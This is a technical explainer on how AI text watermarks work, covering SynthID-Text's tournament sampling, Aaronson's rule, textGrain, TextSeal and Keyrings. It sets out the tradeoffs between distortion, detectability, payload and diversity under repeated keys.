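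Later detectors don't need the model. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) describes one that labels the last part of the shuffled vocabulary green and counts green tokens. This is simple, but the signal can be noisy because the reweighting doesn't favour every green token. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another detector, which gives each token a higher score the later it comes in the shuffled order.

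### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text selects each token by a knockout tournament. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random bits, one for each round. It then draws candidates from the model's distribution, often drawing the same token several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher bit for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

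In an example from Raschka (2026), four words could complete the weather sentence and the tournament has three rounds. The bits are 1, 0, 1 for "grey"; 0, 1, 0 for "overcast"; 0, 0, 1 for "gloomy"; and 1, 0, 0 for "cloudy". Three rounds require eight candidates, so suppose the software draws "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each.

1. In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0. Another "grey" ties with "cloudy" and loses the toss. The last two "greys" meet, so one goes through. "Overcast" ties with "gloomy" at 0 and wins the toss.
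2. In the second round, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0. The other "grey" ties with "cloudy" and wins the toss.
3. In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, and the software writes "grey".

The effect of a round on the probabilities has a simple formula. Let *p* be a token's probability before the round, *g* its bit, and *G* the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. A candidate with a 1 beats every 0 and half of the 1s it meets, so it wins with probability 1 − *G*/2. A candidate with a 0 wins only half of its matches against other 0s, so its chance is (1 − *G*)/2. Either of the two places in a match may hold the token, which doubles the result. In both cases the token's new probability is

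*p*′ = *p*(1 + *g* − *G*)

Applied to Raschka's example, the formula gives:

| Word | Bits | Model's probability | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 1, 0, 1 | 50% | 72.5% | 62.7% | 82.4% |
| "overcast" | 0, 1, 0 | 30% | 13.5% | 25.2% | 7.9% |
| "gloomy" | 0, 0, 1 | 15% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| "cloudy" | 1, 0, 0 | 5% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

These bits favour "grey". If the preceding words were different, the hash would produce different bits, which might favour "overcast". Averaged over keys, *g* and *G* are both one half, so the formula reduces to *p*′ = *p*. Each round is therefore distortion-free, and so is any number of rounds with independent bits.

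This result depends on having exactly two candidates in each match. With three candidates and the original probabilities of 0.6 for "overcast" and 0.4 for "grey", a single round raises the probability of "grey" to 0.784 when only "grey" has a 1 and lowers it to 0.064 when only "overcast" does. When the bits are equal, it stays at 0.4. The average over the four equally likely bit combinations is 0.412, so the watermark slightly distorts the distribution. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a separate setting for providers who want a stronger signal and accept some loss of quality.

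The simplest detector averages the bits of all the tokens in a text over all rounds. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text averages higher. More rounds provide more evidence, but each adds less than the one before. After three rounds in the example, "grey" has 82% of the probability, which leaves less for a fourth round to change. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates for every token, but software can update the probabilities round by round instead.

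### Why Google and Anthropic use it

Aaronson's rule is also distortion-free and is simpler than the tournament Google uses in SynthID-Text. But in Dathathri and colleagues' tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect in texts of the same length, especially at low temperatures, when the model's output is less random. It also preserved more variety among responses at the same level of detectability.

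Both methods add little time to text generation. On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, a 30-round tournament increased the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds, or 0.57%, while Aaronson's rule increased it by 0.26%. The added time doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a much larger model. Neither method requires retraining the model, and detection doesn't require running it.

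Google also had to make the watermark work with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. A watermark could slow this down by making the large model reject more drafts. Dathathri and colleagues designed a version that keeps the acceptance rate the same, provided that the watermark preserves each token's probabilities. However, this version may make the watermark harder to detect.

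Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) notes that SynthID-Text is open source, so other companies can adopt it. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude and says that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. That description fits the setting with two candidates per match. The company also says that the watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens for users to pay for.

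Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the watermark now covers all of them. But for six older models, Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or the settings that exclude unlikely tokens. The method itself works at any temperature above zero. At zero, the model always takes its most likely token, so the watermark has no random draw to replace.

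### Must any influence on word choice make the text worse?

A natural objection to all of these schemes is that the watermark sometimes replaces the word the model would have written with a different one. Since the model's own word was the best it could do, the objection goes, the replacement must be worse, at least sometimes.

The model only assigns probabilities to possible words, and without a watermark the software picks one at random, so the watermark doesn't replace a word the model had already chosen. If the watermark produces "grey" where another draw would have given "overcast", a second unwatermarked draw could have made the same substitution. The reverse happens just as often. Someone who thinks "overcast" is always the better word is objecting to the model's probabilities, which give "grey" 40% of the time with or without a watermark.

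The same reasoning applies to errors. In the earlier "2 + 2 =" example, the green list raised the average chance of a wrong token from 1% to 2.3%. A distortion-free watermark leaves it at 1%, and the average chance of completing a hundred such steps without error stays at 37%.

Marked text differs from unmarked text only in its relation to the key. A detector can pick up this difference because its score depends on both the text and the key. Readers judge a text without knowing the key, and any score that depends on the text alone has the same average for marked and unmarked text.

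The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, though, because it concerns an average over keys, and a provider may use one key for a long time. Under a fixed key, Aaronson's rule and inverse-transform sampling leave nothing to chance: the same probabilities and the same key-derived numbers always produce the same token. Wu and colleagues measure the effect by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For both methods it averages

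1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

which is 0.48 for the two weather words. Permute-and-reweight sampling moves 0.40, because it still makes an ordinary random draw at the end. The green list with δ = 2 moves only about 0.19. At a single step with a known key, then, the distortion-free schemes disturb the probabilities more than the green list does. Their advantage is that the disturbances cancel out across keys.

In practice they also largely cancel out across varied texts under one key, since different preceding words produce different numbers. Hu and colleagues tested this on English-to-Romanian translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The unmarked model scored 21.8 and their two distortion-free watermarks scored 21.7 and 21.8, while a green list with δ = 2 scored 19.5.

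The cancellation may be incomplete in any particular test. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, generated one response to each of 1,000 prompts with several distortion-free schemes. The unmarked model scored 20.2 BLEU on translation. SynthID-Text scored 20.4 and a version of Aaronson's rule 20.5, but a version of inverse-transform sampling scored only 18.0, about the same as a strong green list. An unlucky key could explain the low score, since that version uses the same vocabulary shuffle and list of numbers throughout, but so could a problem with the implementation.

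A fixed key matters most when someone asks the same question twice. Suppose a model answers many questions with a single token each, and each answer has a 99% chance of being right. Without a watermark, a user who gets a wrong answer can ask again and will probably get the right one. Now suppose the model uses Aaronson's rule with a fixed key and numbers that depend only on the preceding words. Average accuracy is still 99%, but about one question in a hundred gets the same wrong answer every time it is asked.

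## Why are some texts hard to mark without changing them?

A distortion-free watermark can leave evidence only where the model might have written something else. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where "Mathematica" is the only right continuation, so the key can't affect the choice of word. Similarly, if Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of someone's essay, the watermark can lie only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. A translation is easier to mark because Claude chooses every word of it.

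The amount of text a detector needs depends on how many choices the model makes and how unpredictable each one is. This amount is easy to calculate for Aaronson's scheme.

### How much evidence each token adds

In Aaronson's detector each token scores −ln(1 − *r*), which averages 1 in unmarked text. In marked text, the average for a token that had probability *p* is

*H*(1/*p*)

where *H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* is a harmonic number. (Entropy, also often written *H*, is *h* from here on.)

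The formula follows from how the scheme selects tokens. When a token with probability 1/*n* is selected, its *r* has the same distribution as the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. Its score then behaves like the time until the last of *n* Geiger counters clicks, if each takes a minute on average. The first click comes after an average of 1/*n* of a minute, the next after a further 1/(*n* − 1), and so on, until the last counter takes a further full minute. These averages add up to *H*(*n*).

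A token with a probability of one half therefore scores *H*(2) = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 on average. Harmonic numbers are also defined between whole numbers, so a token with a probability of 0.9 scores *H*(1/0.9) = 1.07 on average, and one with a probability of 0.1 scores *H*(1/0.1) = 2.93. If every choice in a text is between two such tokens, the average score per token is 0.9 × 1.07 + 0.1 × 2.93, or about 1.26.

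Let *d* be the average surplus over 1. After *T* tokens the total surplus is *Td*, while the standard deviation of an unmarked text's score is √*T*. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations, so a typical marked text reaches the threshold when

*T* = (3.09 / *d*)²

At that length the detector catches about half of marked texts.

| Probabilities of the two words | Entropy per token | Average score per token | Tokens needed to catch half |
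|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1.500 | 38 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 1.255 | 147 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.048 | 4,093 |

These lengths assume that the total score follows a normal distribution. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, uses the exact distribution, which is a Gamma distribution with a longer upper tail. This raises the threshold a little, and the lengths become roughly 50, 170 and 4,200 tokens.

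In the 99% case, nearly all the evidence comes from the unlikely word, which appears about once in a hundred tokens and scores 5.19 on average. The likely word averages 1.006, so the other 99 tokens add little except noise. A detector with access to the probabilities could score only the unlikely words, and would then catch half of the texts after roughly 190 tokens instead of 4,100.

Some newer detectors approximate this. Meta's detector can use a second language model to estimate the entropy at each position and give predictable tokens less weight. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) describes a detector that weights each score by how probable the token was. In Mistral's own tests on 256-token responses, the detector caught 91% to 95% of marked responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

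### The best detection possible

Better detectors can reduce the amount of text needed, but only up to a point. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, found the lowest miss rate that any watermark can achieve. If the watermark is distortion-free and the false positive rate may not exceed α, that miss rate is

Σₓ max(*P*(*x*) − α, 0)

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the model writes the whole response *x*.

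Limiting false positives also limits how many marked responses a detector can catch. A person might write the exact words of a response *x* without using the model, so the detector may flag *x* under at most a share α of all keys. The probability that the model writes *x* and the detector flags it therefore can't exceed α. It also can't exceed *P*(*x*), the probability that the model writes *x* at all. The largest share of marked responses that a detector can catch is the sum, over all possible responses, of the smaller of these two numbers.

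Suppose a user asks for the first hundred prime numbers and the model gives the same list 95% of the time. With a false-positive rate α of 0.1%, any distortion-free watermark must miss at least 94.9% of the responses. An essay can be worded in so many ways that each version has a probability far below α, so the lowest possible miss rate is zero.

For the two-way choices in the table, the formula gives 9, 20 and 129 tokens as the shortest lengths at which a distortion-free watermark could be detected in half of marked texts. All three are close to log₂(1/α) / *h*, or about 10 bits divided by the entropy per token, because the detector needs about 10 bits of evidence to limit false positives to one in a thousand. Sander and colleagues prove a related limit for single tokens, which is that no distortion-free scheme can obtain more evidence from a token than the entropy the key removes from the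 choice.

When entropy (*h*) is low, existing watermarking schemes need far more text than the best possible one. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible watermark needs a number of tokens proportional to ln(1/*h*)/*h*, whereas the guarantees for earlier schemes, including Aaronson's, require a number proportional to 1/*h*². If the entropy falls by a factor of ten, those guarantees require a hundred times as much text, but the best possible scheme needs only somewhat more than ten times as much.

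The scheme that Huang and colleagues construct reaches the limit, but it needs both the model and the prompt to detect a watermark. A detector that has to work for any model may miss up to 37 percentage points more texts in the worst case, though the loss becomes negligible when a text is long and varied enough. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that no design of the random numbers can beat the limit, but that the right design allows a detector that knows nothing about the model to reach it. Their result concerns whole responses and establishes only that such schemes exist, so a provider would still have to adapt one to a model that writes token by token.

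### What changing the distribution buys

A provider that accepts some distortion can go below this limit. Let ε be the total variation between marked and unmarked responses, the share of probability that the watermark moves. If at least 1/α different responses are possible, the lowest miss rate becomes

max(Σₓ max(*P*(*x*) − α, 0) − ε, 0)

so each percentage point of distortion buys at most one percentage point of detection. To catch half of the prime-number lists, the provider would have to replace the usual response with a different one about 45% of the time. The replacement might only use other punctuation, or it might contain a wrong number. The formula treats both as the same amount of distortion, although only the wrong number makes the answer worse.

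For a varied essay, the lowest possible miss rate is already zero without distortion, so in theory distortion can't improve detection. But existing schemes are well short of the theoretical optimum, and some distortion can still help them. Huang and colleagues compared several schemes using a benchmark called MarkMyWords and the small open model Llama-2-7B-chat. The table shows the average number of tokens needed for detection at a false positive rate below 2%.

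| Scheme | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Aaronson's rule | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Huang and colleagues' scheme | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

At temperature 0 only the green list can leave a mark, because it can change which token is most likely. At 0.3 it needs about a fourteenth as much text as Aaronson's rule. At temperature 1 the order is reversed and the green list needs more. Distortion thus buys the most where the model has the least choice, which is also where it costs the most accuracy, as the tests on dates and numbers by Ye and colleagues showed. (The third scheme uses the model for detection and has no protection against editing, so its low figures show how much room for improvement there is rather than what a provider could deploy.)

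### OpenAI's detection rates by length and subject

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, is distortion-free, and its key determines only part of each choice. Rijo reports that the 80% detection rate OpenAI published for 200-token passages applies to text about psychology. At 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, the rate rises to about 95%, with the same 1% target false positive rate. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

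Judging by the psychology figures, passages on a single subject also seem to differ a good deal in how much evidence they contain per token. If they all contained the same amount, doubling the length would multiply the surplus, measured in standard deviations, by √2, and a detection rate of 80% would rise to about 98%, not 95%. The shortfall could come from passages full of names, definitions or quotations, which remain hard to detect even at 400 tokens. By the same calculation, a stricter false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the detection rate at 200 tokens from 80% to just over half.

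Sander and colleagues obtained higher detection rates with their own implementation of textGrain. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answer general questions at temperature 1. TextGrain was detectable in 89% of the 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text also reached 89%, Meta's new scheme 91% and its predecessor 81%, with all four set to preserve the same amount of diversity. Since four different methods came within ten points of each other, the gap from OpenAI's own result probably has more to do with the model and the questions. A small model at temperature 1 tends to have more entropy.

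The textGrain watermark is particularly hard to detect in low-entropy text, where the model's top choice is nearly certain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) finds that if the chance of any other word falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the length of text needed to detect textGrain grows about a hundredfold. With Aaronson's rule and the best detector, it grows only about tenfold. The paper attributes the difference to the fixed size of a table of random numbers that textGrain uses at each step. A larger table would make the watermark easier to detect, up to a point, but would take more computation for every token.

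### Hiding a message uses the same entropy

Some watermarks carry a payload, such as a user number or a model version. This helps a provider trace misuse, but the payload has to fit into the same free choices as the evidence that a watermark is present. According to a theorem in *Distributional Information Embedding* (2025), a distortion-free scheme for long texts can do both if

payload + log₂(1/α) ≤ *Th*

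with the payload in bits, *T* tokens and an entropy of *h* bits per token. A 24-bit payload can distinguish about 17 million users. At a false positive rate of 1%, it brings the total requirement to 24 + 6.6 = 30.6 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for detection alone. In the example with probabilities of 99% and 1%, 300 tokens contain only 24.2 bits. The user number would take up practically all of it and leave nothing to guard against false positives.

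*StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a multi-bit watermark that preserves each token's probabilities on average. The software shuffles the vocabulary and divides it into groups, one for each possible value of the current piece of the message. It sets the probabilities in the matching group to zero and doubles those of certain other tokens to compensate. To read the message, the detector looks for the group whose tokens are missing. It recovered 92% of the bits correctly when the text carried 24 bits in 300 tokens. If errors occur independently, all 24 bits are right only about 14% of the time (0.92²⁴), which limits the watermark's use for identifying a user. An error-correcting code could repair some of the mistakes, but its extra bits would also have to fit into the text.

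Adding a payload can also affect users unequally. If one user's number requires words the model rarely chooses and another's requires common ones, their watermarks differ in strength and, with a green list, in how much they affect quality. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) therefore evaluates a distortion-free scheme by its miss rate for the message that is hardest to detect.

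*QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) describes a method designed to treat all messages alike. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal parts. With four parts, each word choice can carry one of four values, or two bits. The value and the key together select a part, and the software draws a random number within it to choose the word. Suppose "overcast" covers the line from 0 to 0.6 and "grey" covers the rest. The first two parts always produce "overcast" and the last always produces "grey". The third, from 0.5 to 0.75, produces "overcast" 40% of the time. The average over the four parts is 60%, which matches the word's original probability. But if the likelier word had a probability of 99%, three parts would always produce it and the fourth would do so 96% of the time, so the detector could infer almost nothing from that word.

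Zhu and colleagues put 24 bits into 300-token answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and compared their scheme with StealthInk and with MPAC, a green-list scheme that carries a payload.

| Scheme | Bits recovered | Answers detected at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.65 |
| MPAC | 87.7% | 80.6% | 3.79 |
| StealthInk | 74.5% | 24.3% | 2.64 |
| QuantileMark | 95.0% | 100% | 2.76 |

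MPAC clearly affects the text, while StealthInk doesn't measurably change perplexity but is hard to detect. QuantileMark does well on both text quality and detection because its detector runs the model again to reconstruct the line, which normally only the provider can do. Even so, recovering 95% of the bits gives a fully correct user number in only about 29% of answers, again assuming independent errors. When a different model continued web text, a task that gave it more freedom, QuantileMark recovered 98.9% of the bits, which corresponds to a fully correct number in about 77% of answers.

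These schemes use only a small part of the entropy available to them. If a perplexity of 2.65 is a fair measure of the model's uncertainty, each token provides about 1.4 bits, so 300 tokens provide about 420, many times the 30.6 that the theorem requires. Encoding more information in each token doesn't solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of parts from 4 or 8 to 16, the detector still found the watermark but recovered far fewer bits, because a single word is seldom enough to tell which of the 16 narrow parts it came from.

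Anthropic's watermark carries no identifying information, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether a watermark is present. Both companies can therefore use all the available entropy for detection.

### Spending computation instead of quality

WaterMax, which Eva Giboulot and Teddy Furon proposed in 2024, doesn't change the model's probabilities or its random draws. The model writes several ordinary drafts of each chunk of text, and the software uses the key to score them and keeps the one with the highest score. The mark comes only from this selection, whereas WaterSearch chooses among versions that already carry a green-list mark.

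Suppose the software divides a 200-token text into ten chunks and keeps the highest-scoring draft of each, and the scores of unmarked chunks follow a standard normal distribution. The best of two drafts scores 0.56 on average, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42. The score for the whole text is the sum of the ten chunk scores divided by √10, and the detector flags texts that score above 3.09, which gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches about 6% of marked texts with two drafts per chunk, 59% with four and 99% with eight.

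Generating eight drafts takes about eight times the computation of generating one. A provider can produce them in parallel, so users need not wait eight times as long, but the seven extra drafts still use processors that could serve other users. This makes WaterMax an expensive choice for a large chatbot compared with Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text, which add less than 1% to the time per token.

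The selection hardly affects quality, because each draft is an ordinary output of the model and, for a randomly chosen key, distinct drafts are about equally likely to win. Duplicates cause a small distortion, because identical drafts get the same score. If two of three drafts are identical, the other draft wins half the time instead of a third of the time. The same distortion occurs in a three-candidate match in SynthID-Text's tournament. In open-ended writing, two 20-token drafts are rarely identical.

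Predictable text often produces duplicate drafts, so the extra computation helps little. In the example with probabilities of 99% and 1%, a 20-token chunk consists entirely of likely words 82% of the time, so most of the eight drafts would be the same. Drafts of longer chunks would differ more, but a text of the same length would contain fewer chunks, and each chunk allows only one selection.

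## What happens when the same key is used many times?

Under Aaronson's rule with one fixed key, a person who presses "regenerate" may get the same answer again. With the same probabilities and key-derived numbers, the software selects the same first token. The second token then has the same context as before, so it also repeats, and so on to the end of the response. Wu and colleagues call it a key collision when the software uses the same key-derived numbers for more than one choice.

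Different prompts can also get the same random numbers. If the hash covers only the last four tokens, every text that reaches "the weather today was" gets the same numbers at that point. The probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so the next word can still differ, but the same candidates have an advantage each time. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method has a similar limit, because a prompt can have only as many different answers as there are starting points in the list of random numbers.

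Collisions within a single response can trap the model in a loop. When a few tokens recur, the rule tends to select the same next token as before, so the next context repeats too. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) lists such loops among the drawbacks of Aaronson's rule.

### One token, one response or many responses

Wu and colleagues define three levels of preservation. A watermark is step-wise distortion-free if it preserves the probabilities of each token, averaged over keys. It is weakly distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of a whole response, and strongly distortion-free if it preserves the joint distribution of any number of responses. For two responses *x* and *y* to the same prompt under the same key, the strong version requires

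E*ₖ*[*P*ₖ(*x*) *P*ₖ(*y*)] = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*)

Distortion-free rules that use fresh numbers throughout a response meet the weak version. To meet the strong version in the same way, they would also need fresh numbers in every later response, which a limited supply of keys can't provide.

The weather sentence shows how much the levels differ. With "overcast" at 0.6 and "grey" at 0.4, two unmarked answers use the same word 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The table shows how often two answers that share a key use the same word, averaged over keys.

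| Scheme | Chance that both answers use the same word |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 52% |
| SynthID-Text, one round | 58% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 65% |
| Permute-and-reweight | 84% |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | over 90% |
| Aaronson's rule | 100% |

The green list is the only scheme in the table that changes the average probabilities, yet repeated answers vary more under it than under most of the distortion-free schemes, so being distortion-free does not guarantee diversity.

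### Why no watermark can preserve repeated answers

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the software draws two responses independently under the same key *k*. The chance that both are *x* is *P*ₖ(*x*)², and for two unmarked responses it is *P*(*x*)². If the watermark preserves pairs of responses, then

E*ₖ*[*P*ₖ(*x*)²] = *P*(*x*)²

It must also preserve single responses, so E*ₖ*[*P*ₖ(*x*)] = *P*(*x*). The variance of *P*ₖ(*x*) across keys is therefore

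E*ₖ*[*P*ₖ(*x*)²] − (E*ₖ*[*P*ₖ(*x*)])² = *P*(*x*)² − *P*(*x*)² = 0

If the probability of each possible response *x* does not vary between keys, every key gives *x* its original probability. The text is then independent of the key, so a detector flags marked texts exactly as often as unmarked ones. Any watermark that a detector can find must therefore change how repeated answers under the same key relate to each other.

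Wu and colleagues also prove that the tradeoff is gradual, with a watermark becoming weaker the less it shifts the distribution under each key. In the paper on Meta's TextSeal2, Sander and colleagues point out that the diversity remaining under a fixed key is the entropy that the key does not remove. Together with the paper's limit on evidence per token, this means that a distortion-free scheme can gain at most one bit of evidence for each bit of diversity it gives up.

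The theorem has two gaps. It requires the distributions to match exactly, whereas cryptographic watermarks allow a difference that no feasible computation can detect. It also assumes that the software treats every response alike. A provider could instead record each context it has already marked and draw the next token without the watermark whenever that context recurred. The second answer to a prompt would then begin with an ordinary random draw and soon diverge from the first. But the record would have to cover all users, and as it filled with common phrases, less and less new text would carry the watermark.

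### A test with repeated prompts

The benchmark UWBench includes a version of the theorem for repeated prompts. Wu and colleagues state that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone repeatedly sends the same prompt under a fixed key. They also propose a test for the resulting shift in the distribution.

1. The tester collects many answers to each of a set of prompts, both from the original model and from the model under test, whose key stays fixed.
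2. The tester scores every answer, for example by its perplexity, and averages the scores for each prompt.
3. For each prompt, the tester takes the absolute difference between the two models' averages, and then averages these differences over all prompts.
4. The tester repeats the comparison between the original model and an identical copy of it, and subtracts the result, which is due to chance alone.

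The third step has to use the absolute difference because gains on some questions would otherwise cancel out losses on others. Suppose a model gets each of many one-word questions right 60% of the time, and the tester asks each question 100 times. Under Aaronson's rule with a fixed key, the watermarked model gets about 60% of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time. Its accuracy differs from the unwatermarked model's by 40 points on the questions it gets right and 60 points on those it gets wrong, for an average of 48. Subtracting the 5 or 6 points expected by chance leaves a measured shift of about 42 points, even though overall accuracy is still 60% with and without the watermark.

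An ordinary benchmark misses this effect because it asks each question once. UWBench's own translation scores also came from one answer per prompt.

The test needs many answers to detect small shifts. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the test uses 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, Wu and colleagues' error bound implies that chance moves the result by more than 0.067 at most 5% of the time. Reducing that margin to 0.01 would take about 440,000 answers. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer answers may be enough in practice.

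### Changing the key between responses

A provider could avoid collisions between responses by using a new key for each one. But the detector wouldn't know which key to test, so it would have to try them all. If each test has a false positive rate of *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *M* keys wrongly matches an unmarked text is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

If each key has a false positive rate *p* of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts with ten keys, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. With unlimited keys, it would flag every text. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must stay finite and that collisions are inevitable.

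This doesn't rule out a moderate number of keys, because the detector can use a stricter threshold. To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1% with a thousand keys, the test for each key needs a rate of about one in a million. That raises the threshold from 3.09 to 4.75 standard deviations, so the detector needs about 2.4 times as much text as it would with one key. A million keys would require 3.8 times as much. The text requirement grows slowly because an unknown key uses up entropy just as a payload does, and choosing among a thousand keys takes only about 10 bits. But the computation grows in proportion to the number of keys, so using a new key for every chatbot answer is impractical.

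Mistral's Keyrings, announced in December 2026, takes this middle ground. The software holds several sets of keys, or keyrings, and secretly picks one at random for each request. It then selects tokens by Aaronson's rule. Mistral tested 1, 4, 16 and 64 keyrings with eight keys each. With 64 keyrings, two requests have a 1 in 64 chance of sharing a keyring. A detector that tested each keyring separately would need about 1.8 times as much text as it would with a single keyring.

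Mistral measures diversity with Self-BLEU, the average overlap in wording among answers to the same prompt, so a higher score means the answers are more alike. When it compared schemes on its own ML4 model, it allowed Self-BLEU to rise 3.3 points above the level for unmarked text. The detection rates of 91% to 95% for 256-token responses come from that comparison, in which Keyrings did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2.

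### Repeated contexts within a response

Like Hu and colleagues' scheme, SynthID-Text marks each context only once per response. This prevents loops, but two users can still get the same answer because the list of used contexts resets with each response.

TextSeal, which Meta published in May 2026, has two keys, so it can mark a context twice. It uses one key the first time the context appears, the other the second time, and ordinary random numbers after that.

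The amount of signal this loses depends on the kind of text. In long prose by Qwen3.5-9B, Sander and colleagues found that 2.3% of positions were the second occurrence of a three-token context. In short Python programs, the figure was 11%. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the share of positions that repeated an earlier context was 16% for general questions and 34% for programming problems.

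A newer method from AutoMark, a 2026 project by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, can mark repeated contexts without distortion. It relies on a property of the Geiger counters used to explain Aaronson's rule: if a counter hasn't clicked after one minute, the remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. So when "overcast" clicks first, the remaining waiting times of the other words can serve as new random numbers. The software saves them for the next time the context occurs and gives "overcast" a fresh number. The saved times still come from the key, so the detector can find the signal.

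Sander and colleagues tested this on texts that included the model's reasoning. It raised detection from 93.0% to 96.8% for the first 256 tokens of answers to general questions, and from 53.2% to 60.8% for the first 512 tokens of programming answers. They found no measurable distortion.

### Leaving part of each choice to chance

The alternative to using more keys is to let the key determine only part of each choice. Wu and colleagues' beta-watermark does this. It preserves the distribution of single responses when averaged over keys, but shifts it less under each individual key. They report that it significantly reduces bias from collisions on BART-large and LLaMA-2. The smaller shift also makes the watermark weaker, which they prove is unavoidable.

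TextSeal tosses a coin at each token to choose between its two keys, then applies Aaronson's rule. In the weather example with a fair coin, two answers use the same key half the time and are then certain to agree. Otherwise they agree 52% of the time, as unmarked answers do, so overall they agree 76% of the time. Over ten such choices, two answers would match completely about 6% of the time, compared with 0.14% without a watermark and 100% under a single key. A biased coin makes the answers more alike but the watermark easier to detect.

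TextSeal's coin toss makes detection harder because the detector has no record of which key produced each token. It computes a score for each key and averages the two. Only one of the scores contains any signal, so averaging halves the surplus, while the standard deviation falls only by a factor of √2. With a fair coin, the detector therefore needs about twice as much text as it would with a single key.

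#### The entropy budget in textGrain

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, directly limits how much the key may restrict the model's choice of words. Its first author, Xiang Li, gave China Science Daily a simplified example (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In it, a model is equally likely to write that the weather is "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% probability.

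Under any one key, the entropy of this choice falls by 12%, from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, and two answers agree 58% of the time instead of 50%. If the budget were half of the entropy, the probabilities could shift to about 89% and 11%, and two answers would agree 80% of the time.

For a full vocabulary, textGrain works as follows.

1. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into blocks.
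2. It also uses them to fill a table with random numbers. The table has a row for each block and a number of columns.
3. It calculates a set of block probabilities for each column, giving more weight to blocks with high numbers in that column. Averaged over the columns, each block must keep its original probability. The key may remove no more than a set fraction β of the token's entropy.
4. The key selects a column. The software then draws a block using that column's probabilities, and a token from within the block, with ordinary random numbers for both draws.

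The detector rebuilds the table and checks whether the text's tokens tend to fall in blocks with high numbers.

The third step is an optimal transport problem, a type of calculation originally developed for allocating resources. The software solves it by repeated approximation and can't start until the model has computed its probabilities. In Meta's reimplementation, this step took 1.1 to 3.0 milliseconds per token, or 2% to 6% of the total time on Qwen3.5-9B. A stripped-down version took 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds.

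Predictable text can be easier to mark than it is with textGrain, even under the same entropy budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a simple scheme that follows the key's choice with a certain probability and otherwise draws from the model's own distribution. It removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain, but they prove that a detector can find its watermark in some low-entropy texts where no detector could find textGrain's.

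#### Blending the key with noise

TextSeal2, which Meta published later in October 2026, replaces the coin toss with a blend. The software converts each key-derived number into a value *G* with a standard normal distribution, and draws a second such value η at random. It then computes

ρ*G* + √(1 − ρ²) η

and converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. That number is uniform for any ρ, so Aaronson's rule stays distortion-free. At ρ = 0 there is no watermark, and at ρ = 1 the key determines everything. In between, a ρ of 0.64 removes about 30% of a token's entropy, 0.81 about 50% and 0.93 about 70%. AutoMark introduced this blend, and Keyrings offers it as an option.

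Sander and colleagues merge TextSeal's two keys into a single *G*, so the detector no longer has to average two scores. This lets a provider publish one of the two keys. With ρ = 0.9, a detector using only the public key detected 67% of 200-token answers.

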